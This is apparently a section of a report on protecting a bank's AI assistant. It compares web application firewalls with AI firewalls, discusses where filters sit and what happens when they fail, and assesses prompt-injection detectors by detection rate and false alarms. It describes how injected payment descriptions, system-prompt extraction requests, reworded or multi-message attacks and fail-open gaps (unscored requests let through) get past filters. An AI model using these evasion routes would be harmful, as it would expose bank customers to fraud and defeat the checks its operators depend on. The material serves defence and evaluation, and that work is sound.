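Attackers who find customers' data still need to get it out of the network, so all outgoing traffic passes through a proxy called an egress gateway. The bank lists which outside addresses each service may contact, and the gateway blocks everything else. Model servers need no outside connections, while a currency tool might need one. The riskiest tool is one that can open any web page, because the page's address can carry data to whoever runs the site.

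The egress gateway cannot protect the customer's phone. If an answer contains a link or an image from an outside site, the phone contacts that site directly. So the application must restrict links before it sends the answer, which was one of the changes Blue41 and Bunq discussed.

Chandramouli and Butcher note that an egress gateway can also present credentials to outside partners on an application's behalf. A bank that rents a model can use this to keep the provider's access key out of the application, so an attacker who takes over the application can't copy the key from it. The keys that encrypt the document store and the logs should be in a separate key-management system, preferably one with hardware that can use a key without revealing it.

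Prompt logs contain the contexts sent to the model and its replies. Investigators need them after an attack, but the full text is too sensitive to keep for long. A bank could keep a short record of who asked, which records the store released and which tools ran for as long as its auditors require. It could store the full text separately, encrypt it with a different key and delete it sooner. Darapaneni and colleagues distinguish seven states of information, including retrieved, inferred and generated, and argue that each raises separate retention questions. A prompt log entry may contain information in several of these states.

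Old logs can also contain prompt injections that still work. If employees use an AI tool to search the logs, it will read the same malicious text that the customer assistant read.

### A model in the bank or at a cloud provider

When a bank runs the model on its own servers, the context stays within its network, and the bank's own administrators are the people best placed to read it. But the bank has to buy and maintain expensive hardware, and it can use only models whose developers let customers run them.

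With a hosted model, the gateway sends the context to a cloud provider. Encryption protects the text in transit, but the provider normally has to decrypt it before the model can process it. The contract and settings determine whether the provider stores the text, for how long, and whether its staff may review it for abuse. A bank can also run a model on rented cloud machines, where it controls the software and the provider controls the hardware.

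Large cloud providers offer private connections to their hosted models. The bank gets an address for the model service inside its own network, and the traffic avoids the public internet. The bank can then block the service's public address. It should also limit the private connection to its own cloud account. Otherwise, an intruder could open an account with the same provider and send the bank's data there through the approved connection. These measures don't change what the provider can see when the text arrives.

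Data masking reduces how much customer data the provider receives. Software replaces names, account numbers and other identifiers with placeholders before the context leaves the bank, then restores the real values in the reply. The model can answer the balance question without the customer's name or account number. The application could even withhold the balance and insert it after the model has written the sentence.

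Masking works best for fields whose contents the bank knows in advance. A payment description is free text, so it may identify someone through an address or a medical appointment even without a name. If the software removes too much, the assistant's answers get worse. Masking also adds some delay and creates a table linking placeholders to real people, which needs as much protection as the original records. It offers little defence against prompt injection because it looks for personal data, which hostile instructions may not contain.

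Confidential computing protects text while a processor is working on it. Ordinary encryption covers stored data and data crossing a network, but a server has to decrypt the text in its memory, where a malicious administrator might read it. A trusted execution environment is an area where the hardware encrypts the memory and isolates the program from the rest of the machine. Amanna and Shinde give AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX as examples.

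Before sending anything, the bank can demand remote attestation, which is cryptographic evidence that the protected area is genuine and runs the expected software. The hardware signs a measurement of the program it has loaded, and the bank's gateway sends data only if this matches the measurement of the version the bank has approved.

Attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that it handles the text safely. An approved program could still save every prompt, so somebody has to inspect the code first, and a provider may be unwilling to show customers the code of a commercial service. The bank also has to approve a new measurement after every update. The encryption slows processing by an amount that depends on the hardware and the workload, and it has to cover the graphics processors that run most large models. Neither attestation nor encryption would stop a harmful payment description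 from reaching the model.

Amanna and Shinde consider confidential computing the missing piece of secure AI in healthcare. They work for Google Cloud, which sells it, and their paper is a design proposal. For an assistant that answers routine account questions, masking probably removes more risk for less effort. Confidential computing is more attractive when the model has to read whole files that masking would make useless.

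### How much segmentation helps

There is little evidence for micro-segmentation, considering how widely it is recommended. In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) used data from a university and a life-care organisation to model each one's network as a graph, with machines as points and permitted connections as lines. They then calculated how far an intruder could get and in how many steps. Micro-segmentation improved their measures of exposure and robustness by 60% to 90%. At the university, where they also had data on software flaws, it reduced the number of ways to exploit those flaws by 99%, although the flaws remained.

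These figures describe possible routes through a model of the network, and nobody tested them by attacking the real network. Basta and colleagues assumed that every machine could connect to every other before segmentation, which would exaggerate the benefit for an organisation that already had some internal firewalls. One of the four researchers works for ditno, which sells micro-segmentation.

NIST's guide to example systems, completed in June 2025, is closer to practice. The project teams built 19 zero-trust systems in a laboratory and ran scenarios that included stolen credentials and calls between services. The demonstrations check whether each system grants or refuses access as intended, but do not measure how many attacks it would stop. The stolen credentials belong to people, and the scenarios for calls between services start with two healthy services that the system can identify,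 so neither set covers the theft of a service credential.

In the project, however, many products from different suppliers did not work together without custom connections. A system could also have several policy decision points that did not share information, so one might have data showing that a laptop was unsafe while another had data showing that its user was behaving suspiciously. A bank that buys its model gateway, database and network from three suppliers could easily have the same problem.

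A bank can measure how segmented its network is. Dube (2026), in *How segmented is my network?*, defines segmentedness as the share of possible pairs of machines that policy blocks from communicating. If each segment of the assistant's network counts as one machine, there are 28 possible pairs. The bank allows 14 of them to communicate, so the segmentedness is 50%, compared with 0% for a flat network.

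In a network with thousands of machines, the bank can estimate this share from a random sample of pairs. The standard formula for a margin of error of 10 percentage points at 95% confidence gives 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1² = 96.04, so 97 pairs are enough, however large the network is. However, the measure gives every pair the same weight. A new connection from the public edge straight to core banking would be a disaster but would lower the assistant's score by less than four points.

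Segmentation is also hard to implement. Dube (2026), in *Why network segmentation projects fail*, surveyed 400 American practitioners with experience of failed projects, who rated 12 possible causes on a five-point scale. Fears of outages or disruption that limited how fully they could deploy segmentation averaged highest, at 4.2, but the lowest-rated cause averaged 3.8, so the ranking means little. Because the survey covered only failed projects, it cannot show how common failure is. Dube, who works at Cisco, also cites recent research noting a lack of empirical studies of segmentation in real organisations.

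To reduce the risk of outages, CISA suggests segmenting one application or workflow at a time and first running new rules in a mode that reports violations without blocking them. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest recording which requests services make today and writing the rules from that record. The bank should review this record before enforcing the rules, since it may include connections that nobody needs or that an intruder made. A new assistant is a good place to start because it has few connections and its developers know them. Core banking systems will take longer because a forgotten overnight job could fail when the rules take effect.

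## What does an AI firewall inspect that a web application firewall does not?

A bank usually has a web application firewall (WAF) at the public edge of its network long before it builds an AI assistant. The WAF blocks requests that resemble known technical attacks, such as a fragment of a database command typed into a form. An AI firewall may inspect the same request, but it checks for text that would mislead a model.

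### How a WAF scores a request

A request from a phone or browser contains a method such as GET (fetch something) or POST (submit something), an address, headers that describe the message, and often a body containing data. The web application firewall separates these parts and compares them with a list of rules.

Many WAFs use the Core Rule Set, a free collection of rules from OWASP. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, the rules only detect, and a separate step decides whether to block. A match adds 5 points to the request's score if the rule is rated critical, 4 if it is rated an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. One critical rule matches when the header that gives the body's length contains anything except digits. Once all the request rules have run, the WAF blocks the request if its score has reached the threshold, which OWASP CRS recommends setting at 5.

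The WAF then checks the application's response against other rules, with a default threshold of 4. Blocking at this stage can keep leaked data from reaching an attacker, but the application has already handled the request and may, for example, have transferred money.

More than 50 rules cover SQL injection, so a real attack of that type can easily score 15 or 20. A rarer attack may match a single rule and score only 5, which is why OWASP CRS warns against higher thresholds. Still, operators of a new installation often start with a threshold as high as 10,000 and lower it in steps, so that false alarms don't block customers in the meantime. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for other companies' websites, has its own managed rules and also offers a version of the CRS rules. Its thresholds for that version are 25, 40 and 60, so several rules have to match before it acts.

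A WAF can also limit how many requests one IP address or access key sends in a given time. This slows password guessing. With a language model, it also controls spending, because every answer takes a lot of computing.

### Why a bank's fixed operations suit a WAF

*Cloudflare announces Firewall for AI* (Molteni, 2024) uses a bank to explain why language models are harder to protect than ordinary applications. A conventional banking app offers a short list of operations, such as "GET /balance" and "POST /transfer", and its developers know what each should contain. A balance request might need an account number of a known length, and a transfer might need two accounts, an amount and a currency. The bank can refuse any request that doesn't match.

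The payment description is an exception because it is free text. A WAF can check it for database commands and scripts, but a sentence written to mislead a model may contain neither.

An assistant receives free text, and the customer's app might send every message in the same text field to one endpoint, "POST /chat". The WAF can still check the format, size and frequency of the messages. But a customer asking for her balance and an attacker trying to extract the assistant's instructions use the same operation, with different words in the field.

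### Where the comparison with SQL injection breaks down

David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, because a model has no counterpart to parameterised queries. Security teams experienced with SQL injection may expect to handle prompt injection the same way.

The application behind a bank's WAF should use parameterised queries, so a SQL injection that gets past the WAF will normally fail anyway. The model behind an AI firewall has no equally reliable protection and may follow an attacker's instructions if the firewall misses them.

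David C is also wary of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can reword a prompt injection in infinitely many ways. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps Reference Architecture* makes a similar argument about regular expressions, the search patterns that many WAF rules use, and concludes that other language models must do the filtering. Cloudflare sells such filters, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion. A classifier can recognise some rewordings that no pattern covers, but its result is still an estimate. David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who understand how their products reduce it.

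SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. It took about a decade of breaches before safer defaults made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave of breaches if companies build generative AI into most of their applications without designing for prompt injection.

### How an AI firewall processes a message

Cloudflare's documents describe in detail how its AI firewall processes a message. Molteni's 2024 announcement described Firewall for AI, a product still in development. The first public version, released in March 2025, could find AI services and detect personal data. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps is now generally available* (2026) announced the full product a year later.

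An AI firewall needs to know which addresses lead to a model. Cloudflare (2025) first searched its logs for the address that several AI providers use for chat, but found few matches. Response speed was a better clue, because about 80% of AI endpoints sent their answers at less than 4 kilobytes a second, compared with roughly 3% of responses from all servers. Cloudflare then removed other known sources of slow responses, such as health checks and invoice generators, and endpoints whose answers hardly varied in size, which left about 30,000 endpoints.

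This method needs enough real traffic to work, so a bank shouldn't rely on it for a new assistant. Cloudflare's *Get started with AI Security for Apps* explains how to add an endpoint by hand and label it. Cloudflare doesn't scan prompts sent to an endpoint without the label.

Next, the filter has to find the prompt inside the request. Most AI services use JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields, but they put the prompt in different fields. Cloudflare recognises the formats of the large AI providers. If it doesn't recognise the format, it scans the entire body, which can cause false alarms. For example, a customer's name in a separate field could set off the check for personal data even though the model never receives it. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps*, an August 2026 overview, states that the product handles only JSON requests.

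Cloudflare then scores the prompt from 1 to 99. In Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, a score below 20 means a high likelihood of injection, 20 to 49 a moderate likelihood, and 50 or more a low one. The bank chooses the score below which it acts. It can also combine the score with other information. For example, it can block a moderately suspicious prompt only if the sender also appears to be an automated program.

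Other detectors look for personal data and banned topics. Regular expressions work well for a full card number, which has a fixed format, but they miss a sentence that mentions a customer's bank and the last four digits of her card. Cloudflare therefore added a model that uses the surrounding words to recognise names, phone numbers and similar items. The bank writes a short description of each topic, and the filter scores how relevant each prompt is to it. Cloudflare suggests that a financial company might want to detect discussions of particular securities.

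At a bank, the personal-data check could flag legitimate requests. One of Cloudflare's examples of an attempt to extract sensitive data is a request to show the transactions on a given card, which a customer could make about her own card. The check is more useful when staff use an outside company's model, which may not need customers' details.

After scoring a prompt, the filter can allow it, log it, block it or require the sender to pass a test that deters automated programs. Cloudflare's sample reply to a blocked prompt is a request to rephrase it. This is reasonable for an innocent customer, but it also reveals to an attacker that the filter flagged the prompt.

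Redaction, which masks the sensitive part and forwards the rest, takes more work. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, offers a filter that does this before calling the model. The security company NeuralTrust warns that its sample code for the network edge does not redact, so the customer would need extra code to put the altered text back into the right field of the original request.

The last step is to inspect the answer, where products differ most. Cloudflare's *AI Security for Apps fields* lists eight results that a bank can use in its rules, and all eight describe the incoming prompt. For answers, Cloudflare relies on an older WAF feature that can log sensitive data such as card numbers. A fake request to log in again contains no card number, so this feature probably would not detect the kind of message shown in the Bunq test.

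### Streamed answers, long documents and long conversations

Chat services usually stream their answers, displaying each word or so as the model produces it. A customer may therefore read the beginning of a harmful answer before the output filter receives the end.

*Streaming for AI Guardrails*, from the network security company F5, describes one solution. F5 collects the entire answer and scans it before sending it to the application. The customer sees nothing until the scan has finished, and F5 acknowledges that this breaks the effect of live typing. If the model takes eight seconds to write an answer, the customer waits eight seconds plus the scan time. Scanning and releasing one sentence at a time would be faster, but the filter could not take back a sentence that becomes harmful only in light of the next one. For a bank, waiting is probably the better choice when an answer contains links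 or payment details.

Long documents may exceed the amount of text a filter can inspect. The preview version of Microsoft's network filter, Prompt Shield, truncated anything longer than 10,000 characters, which is three or four pages and much less than a typical loan agreement. It also didn't inspect uploaded files.

A bank can split a long document and scan each part, but each additional scan raises the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless passages and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless 20-passage document is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Splitting can also separate two passages that are harmful only in combination. For the customer's chat, a bank can more simply limit prompt length, using Cloudflare's estimated token count to refuse very long prompts.

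An attacker can spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. A filter's ability to detect this depends on how the bank built its app. Cloudflare's filter extracts every message in the usual chat format, so it can scan the whole conversation if the phone sends all the messages each time. If the phone sends only the newest message and the bank's server stores the rest, a filter at the edge receives one message at a time.

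If the filter scans the full history, one blocked message could cause it to block every later request in that conversation, unless the application removes the message from the history.

### Two requests, two filters

Suppose an attacker sends a balance request with a fragment of a database command in place of the account number. If three critical rules match, the request scores 15, above the threshold of 5, and the WAF blocks it. The AI firewall doesn't examine the request, because the balance endpoint doesn't lead to a model. If the attacker put the same fragment into a chat message, the WAF could still match it in the request body, but the AI firewall might classify it as harmless, because it contains no instructions for a model.

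Now suppose a logged-in user asks the assistant, in ordinary English, to repeat the instructions the bank gave it. The request has a valid format and contains no code, so it scores zero with the WAF. The AI firewall extracts the sentence and might score it 15, and a rule that blocks anything below 20 would then stop it. A less direct version might score 35 and pass. The bank could block everything below 50, but it would then turn away more innocent customers.

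| | WAF | AI firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Unit inspected | One request or response, divided into address, headers and body | The meaning of a prompt and, depending on the product and its position, the conversation, retrieved records and answer |
| Decision rule | Add points for each matching pattern and block at a threshold | Estimate how likely the text is to be an attack and apply the bank's threshold |
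| Treatment of responses | Match patterns such as card numbers, then log or block | Varies by product, from no inspection to changing or blocking the answer |
| Typical misses | Plainly worded attacks; flaws in an application's own logic | Unfamiliar wordings; attacks spread over several messages; text that reaches the model by another route |

### What Akamai and Microsoft offer

Akamai, which also runs a large network in front of other companies' websites, sells a product still called Firewall for AI. Akamai says in a March 2025 brief, *Firewall for AI*, that the product inspects both prompts and answers. It can log a problem, block a prompt or answer, or change an answer while keeping the conversation natural. As described, it covers answers better than Cloudflare's product does. Akamai's *Protect your AI apps* describes the product's availability as limited, so a bank would have to ask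 whether it can buy it.

Akamai's brief also lists protection against data poisoning and model backdoors, but these claims are harder to accept because attackers usually introduce both during a model's development or training. A filter might catch some of the resulting prompts or answers, but it can't repair the model. Molteni's announcement claims less and leaves poisoned training data to the people who design and train the system.

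Microsoft's network filter inspects what employees send from company devices to services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot, whereas Cloudflare and Akamai protect a company's own AI service from its users. Microsoft's *Protect enterprise generative AI applications with Prompt Shield (Preview)* presents this filtering as part of zero trust, on the principle that an organisation should treat every prompt as potentially malicious.

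This traffic is encrypted, so the filter has to decrypt it before reading the prompt. The bank must install software on employees' devices and set up certificates for decryption. Microsoft has since renamed the feature "prompt injection protection". Entra Diff's *Protect enterprise generative AI apps with prompt injection protection* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that by late August administrators could use a Microsoft-managed certificate instead of their own. The character limit comes from the preview and may also have changed.

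Microsoft says the feature "blocks adversarial prompts and jailbreak attempts before they reach AI models". Akamai makes similar claims, and neither company gives a detection rate with them. By David C's standard, a bank should treat these claims as descriptions of what the product is for.

### Where to put the filter

In the network described earlier, a bank could place an AI firewall at the public edge, at the model gateway, inside the application, or between an agent and its tools. The position determines which text the firewall can inspect.

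| Position | What the filter can inspect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Network edge | The customer's message and the finished answer | Retrieved records, tool results and the bank's instructions |
| Model gateway | The whole context and every reply, including requested tool calls | The origin of each passage, unless the application marks it |
| Inside the application | Each passage separately, along with its origin | Anything the developers forget to send to the filter |
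| Between agent and tool | Each operation before it runs and each result before the model reads it | False or harmful answers that involve no tool |

An AI firewall is easiest to set up at the edge, because the bank's developers don't have to change the application. There it can also block an attack before it reaches the bank's servers, and use the WAF's data about the sender. But it cannot inspect text that the application retrieves later. In the Bunq test, an edge filter could have caught the attack only in the answer on its way back to the customer's phone.

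A filter at the model gateway would receive the payment description along with everything else in the context, but it may be unable to identify who wrote each part. NeuralTrust warns that the detectors in its sample set-up receive the bank's instructions, the retrieved text and the user's message as one block. Microsoft says its filters work better when the application marks which text came from the system, the user and the assistant.

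A gateway can also inspect only part of what an agent does when the agent runs at a cloud provider. For agents hosted by Microsoft, NeuralTrust says its gateway can inspect the user's input, the final answer and the tool calls listed in the response, but not the model's internal reasoning. If the agent has already completed a tool call on the provider's servers, the gateway can only report it.

The application has the most information about where text came from. It can label a passage as a payment description written by a stranger, so that the filter checks it separately and applies a stricter threshold than it does to the customer's own question. But the injection in the Bunq test was hard to recognise in isolation, and checking the whole context can reveal how passages work together. A bank with a sensitive assistant may need both checks, and every development team in the bank would have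 to build the per-passage check correctly.

An AI firewall may be most valuable in front of an agent's tools. Microsoft's Foundry platform can check the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output, though the two tool checks are still in preview. TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway for AI agents, runs checks before and after each tool call and doesn't run the tool if the first check fails. Some of these checks, such as a limit on the amount of a payment, apply a fixed rule and require no estimate.

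### Delay

Filtering adds a delay, but language models are already slow to respond. Cloudflare found that most AI endpoints take more than a second to respond, while most others take less. A customer would hardly notice a check lasting a tenth of a second in a chat, though they would notice it on a balance screen.

Cloudflare says it runs its detectors in parallel, so adding another has no significant effect on delay. This holds as long as the new detector isn't the slowest. Three detectors that take 40, 60 and 90 milliseconds would add 190 milliseconds if run one after another, but 90 if run in parallel. Cloudflare also says its network can reach about 95% of the world's population within about 50 milliseconds. That figure is the travel time to its data centres and does not include the time to scan a prompt.

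The delay grows with the number of checks. The balance question in the previous section required two calls to the model, so a filter at the gateway would inspect two contexts and two replies. At 90 milliseconds each, these four checks would add 360 milliseconds. For an agent that calls the model 20 times, the same checks would add 3.6 seconds. The bank could reduce the delay by scanning only new text, but the filter would then no longer inspect the context as a whole.

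### When the filter is down

Every filter in the path of a request can fail, so the bank has to decide in advance whether traffic then passes without inspection (failing open) or stops (failing closed).

Cloudflare had a failure of the second sort on 5 December 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). Its WAF holds the body of each request in memory for inspection, and the company was raising the limit from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular set of tools for building websites. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so engineers switched it off, which triggered a programming error that had gone unnoticed for years. Although no attacker was involved, websites accounting for 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors for about 25 minutes.

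A longer outage on 18 November had started with a faulty update to the classifier that identifies automated visitors. Cloudflare concluded in *Code Orange* (2025) that if such a classifier fails, traffic should pass with a default classification. The company also expects to let customers choose whether some services fail open or fail closed.

Failing open makes sense for a public website, where a few unidentified bots do less harm than an outage. It is much more dangerous for an agent that can make payments, because anyone able to overload the filter could then reach the model without inspection. Failing closed can lock out legitimate users. Microsoft's preview filter, for example, blocked further requests once it reached its rate limit, so unusually heavy use could have cut employees off from their AI tools.

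A filter can also fail open without anyone choosing it. According to Cloudflare's *cf.llm.prompt.injection_score*, a score of 100 means that Cloudflare did not score the request, so a rule that blocks scores below 20 lets it through. A bank that wants to fail closed needs another rule to block unscored requests to its AI endpoints. Changes to the product can have a similar effect. When Cloudflare revised its categories of personal data in 2026, its *Updated PII detection for AI Security for Apps* warned that existing rules would no longer match any category it had removed or renamed.

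A bank can make different choices for different functions. If the filter goes down, the assistant could keep answering general questions about opening hours and fees while the application withholds customers' records and turns off the assistant's tools. Customers could still check their balances on the ordinary screen, which doesn't need a model.

### Why the bank still needs a WAF

An AI assistant runs on ordinary web software, which attackers can exploit without involving the model. Cloudflare added a rule for another form of SQL injection on 1 September 2026, almost 30 years after researchers first described the technique. Releasebot's *Application Security Updates & Release Notes* records that on 18 November Cloudflare issued six emergency rules for a flaw called Java4Shell. At first it set them only to log matches, because it was concerned about false alarms. An AI firewall that scores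 the meaning of prompts would be a poor tool for finding malformed data in a header.

WAFs also miss many attacks. In July 2026 the developers of Next.js, a framework for building websites, disclosed nine flaws. Cloudflare had or could write WAF rules for four of them. Two of the others were errors in the framework's logic, and a malicious request exploiting a third looked exactly like a legitimate one. Cloudflare urged customers to install the corrected software immediately.

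A WAF at the edge of the bank's network also doesn't inspect database queries that a model writes from a customer's message, because the application sends them to a tool inside the network. The tool's developers still have to use parameterised queries, as they would for a web form.

A bank cannot use Cloudflare's AI Security for Apps in place of Cloudflare's WAF, because the product is part of the WAF. The bank has to switch on the WAF before it can use the AI scores in its rules.

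## How does a detector decide, and what do its mistakes cost?

An AI firewall is only as good as its detector, the classifier that scores text as safe or malicious. A detector can use hand-written patterns, models trained on examples, a second LLM acting as a judge, or a mixture of these. Every detector misses some attacks and blocks some innocent customers.

### Patterns, classifiers and judges

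A pattern detector checks prompts against a hand-written list of phrases and regular expressions. Shire and Kim (2026) built a simple one as a baseline in *PIDS-Bench*. It flags any prompt that contains a phrase for overriding instructions, an attempt to extract the operator's instructions, a request to play a role, or signs of encoded text. Such a detector needs no training, runs quickly and is easy to explain to an auditor.

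Pattern matching is weak against rewording, as David C warned. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested the patterns in prompt-shield, an open-source tool that Munirathinam develops, on 8,276 attacks from three public test sets. The patterns caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtle indirect injections that avoided the usual keywords. The carefully written payment description in the Bunq test probably belonged to the harder group.

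A trained classifier learns from examples. In *PromptShield*, Jacob, Alzahrani and colleagues (2025) trained a general language model on 20,000 texts, roughly half labelled as harmless and half as injections. Training adjusts the model until its output, a number between 0 and 1, is high for injections and low for harmless text. The harmless examples included everyday chat as well as text from applications, because a version trained without chat flagged far more harmless conversation.

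Larger models make better classifiers. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless inputs, a version with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) caught 94.8% of the attacks in the test, while a version with 184 million caught 43.2%. Small classifiers remain popular because they are fast. In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) measured about 15 milliseconds per check for their own small classifier and nearly eight seconds for GPT-4o, a leading commercial LLM at the time.

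An LLM judge needs no special training, because the bank only has to write a question for it. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, gave two open models the user's request and the text that a tool had returned, and asked whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user had not asked for. The score was the probability that the model would begin its answer with "Yes" rather than "No". Unlike most classifiers, such a judge can take the customer's intention into account. With thresholds set to flag 1% of harmless tool results, the judges caught 54% to 78% of injections in two simulated tests of agents, while the best dedicated classifier caught 82% in one and 100% in the other. Because a judge is also an LLM reading hostile text, an attacker can try to inject instructions into it too.

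A bank can combine detectors, for example by checking everything against patterns, which takes little compute, and sending only doubtful cases to a judge. If the firewall blocks any prompt that either of two detectors flags, the bank catches more attacks but gets the false alarms of both. Munirathinam added a detector that compares text with known attacks and tolerates synonyms. It caught many more attacks in one test set without adding false alarms on the set's 56 harmless examples. On a harder set of 339 harmless sentences, however, false alarms rose from 3 to 13.

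Requiring both detectors to agree before flagging a prompt reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Suppose each catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, and their mistakes are independent. Together they would catch about 90% of attacks and wrongly flag only 0.01% of harmless prompts. Real detectors often learn from similar examples and make similar mistakes, so the reduction in false alarms would be smaller.

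### From a score to a decision

The bank sets a threshold on the score, as with Cloudflare's filter, but for the detectors in this section a high score means suspicious text. Many detectors come with a threshold of 0.5, but a score above 0.5 often doesn't mean that the text is more likely than not to be an attack. When Jacob and colleagues tested PromptGuard, a classifier from Meta, a threshold of 0.5 caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless inputs. To lower the false positive rate to about 1%, they had to raise the threshold to 0.99988, which reduced detection to 12.8%.

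Retraining a detector can also change its best threshold, even when nothing else about the detector changes. Shire and Kim trained the same classifier five times with different random starting points, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. A bank therefore has to reset the threshold whenever its supplier retrains the model.

Jacob and colleagues recommend starting from the false positive rate the bank can tolerate. The bank scores a collection of harmless and malicious texts, calculates both error rates at every possible threshold, and picks the threshold whose false positive rate is closest to its target. The researchers chose their own thresholds on the data they used for testing, which makes the results look better, and they say they should have used separate data. The collection also has to be large, because at a target of 0.1%, 1,000 harmless prompts would produce about one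 false alarm, which is too few to measure the rate reliably.

Three figures describe the results:

- The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it wrongly flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are attacks.

Precision depends on the traffic as well as on the detector. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a study of LLM judges, gives the relationship, which follows from Bayes' rule:

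precision = (d × h) / (d × h + f × (1 − h))

Here d is the detection rate, f is the false positive rate and h is the hostile share of traffic. When h is very small, even a low false positive rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

### A day with a million prompts

Suppose a bank's AI services receive 1,000,000 prompts in a day and 1,000 of them are attacks, so the attack share h is 0.1%. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 950 attacks and misses 50. It also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless prompts. Only about 9% of the 10,940 alarms are real. If analysts spent two minutes on each false alarm, they would need 333 hours to review one day's worth.

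With a false positive rate of 0.1% and the same detection rate, the detector would raise 999 false alarms, and about 49% of all alarms would be real. But a bank that lowers the false positive rate by raising the threshold also catches fewer attacks. The next table shows the same day with the rates that Jacob and colleagues measured for their largest detector.

| False positive rate | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Harmless prompts flagged | Alarms that are real |
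|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 948 | 52 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.5% | 878 | 122 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 653 | 347 | 999 | 40% |
| 0.05% | 475 | 525 | 500 | 49% |

Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% catches 295 more attacks and flags 8,991 more harmless prompts, or about 30 for each extra attack caught. That could be a good trade for an agent that makes payments, but it would be a poor one for an assistant that explains fees, where a successful attack does little harm. A bank with both should use a different threshold for each.

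The hostile share in this example is a guess, and a lower share would make the alarms even less reliable. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, use 0.01% in their own example. At that share, a detector that caught every malicious query but had a 1% false positive rate would block about 100 harmless queries for every malicious one.

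Precision also depends on what the harmless traffic looks like. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that scored a random attack above a random harmless case 88% of the time. When 2% of cases were attacks, it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. Its precision was 12% when all the harmless cases were ordinary and 4% when all of them were hard to distinguish from attacks.

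### Fourteen tries

An attacker can usually try more than once, so a detector that catches 95% of attacks may still let one through. If each try had an independent 5% chance of passing, an attacker who made 14 tries would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95¹⁴).

In practice, repeated attempts are not independent. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so sending an identical message 14 times works no better than sending it once. Small changes in wording may not help much either if the detector recognises the underlying idea.

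Other attackers need only one try, because detectors tend to miss whole classes of attack. One of Liu's tests used injected instructions to perform an unrelated, harmless-looking task. One detector caught 93% of these injections, but it had been trained on material from the same test. The next best caught 39%, and no other caught more than 20%.

An attacker's chance of success can also change from one try to the next. In an adaptive attack, the attacker learns from each refusal and will improve, but a bank that counts suspicious messages can become stricter. Munirathinam's tool tracks these messages by source. In a test, after ten messages from one source had each scored just too low to block, the tool blocked a later message from that source even though it scored lower still. This works only if the bank can tell that the messages come from the same person.

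### Harmless text that sets off alarms

Many false alarms come from individual words. Li and Liu found that detectors had learned to associate words such as "ignore" and "cancel" with attacks, whatever the rest of the sentence meant. Bank customers may use these words when they want to cancel a card or ask whether they can ignore a letter.

To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test called NotInject. They looked for words that were much more common in known attacks than in harmless text, and used an LLM and three human reviewers to help remove irrelevant ones. They had an LLM write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words. PromptGuard flagged 99% of these sentences, and a popular open detector called ProtectAI v2 flagged 43%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, flagged almost none, but it caught only 28% of the attacks in a separate test.

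To fix this, they fed each item in the classifier's vocabulary to it separately. A single word cannot be an attack, so any word the classifier flagged revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from the flagged words, added them to the training data and retrained the classifier from scratch. The share of NotInject sentences it wrongly flagged fell from 36% to 13%, and it caught slightly more attacks than before. They called the new classifier InjecGuard and later published it as PIGuard.

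Some newer filters do better. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a filter called Granite wrongly flagged about 2% of the NotInject sentences with one trigger word and 11% of those with three. The paper's own filter flagged none. However, NotInject has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to prepare for it.

Shire and Kim's results suggest that such preparation may not carry over to other text. One classifier they trained scored above 0.98 on F1, which combines precision and detection rate and has a maximum of 1, but it still flagged about a third of a set of harmless prompts about security topics from public collections. No threshold brought that share below 10% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on sentences the researchers had written, but most of those on the public prompts remained.

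These tests use deliberately difficult text, so a bank's false positive rate across all its traffic should be much lower. But customers who report fraud often paste in the suspicious message, and security staff routinely discuss attacks. A detector with a low average false positive rate could still be nearly useless to these groups.

### A good score on the wrong test

Liu's study is the most useful of these for a bank that runs agents, because it tests detectors on the text they would have to screen. An agent mostly reads tool results, such as account records and confirmations, which look different from customers' messages. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for two simulated sets of tasks, without any LLM, and recorded what the tools returned. These results contained no attacks, so every alarm on them was false. Liu then inserted attacks, replayed the same calls and labelled every result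 that had changed as injected.

In one banking task, the user asks the agent to change a password and pay a bill. PIGuard gave the password tool's short confirmation of the change a score of 1.00, the highest possible. At its standard threshold, PIGuard wrongly flagged 29.5% of the tool results in that set of tasks. A task usually involves several tool results, and one flag is enough to stop it, so PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the tasks with no attacker present. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of the tool results, so a bank that tested it only on emails would have greatly underestimated how often it flags tool results.

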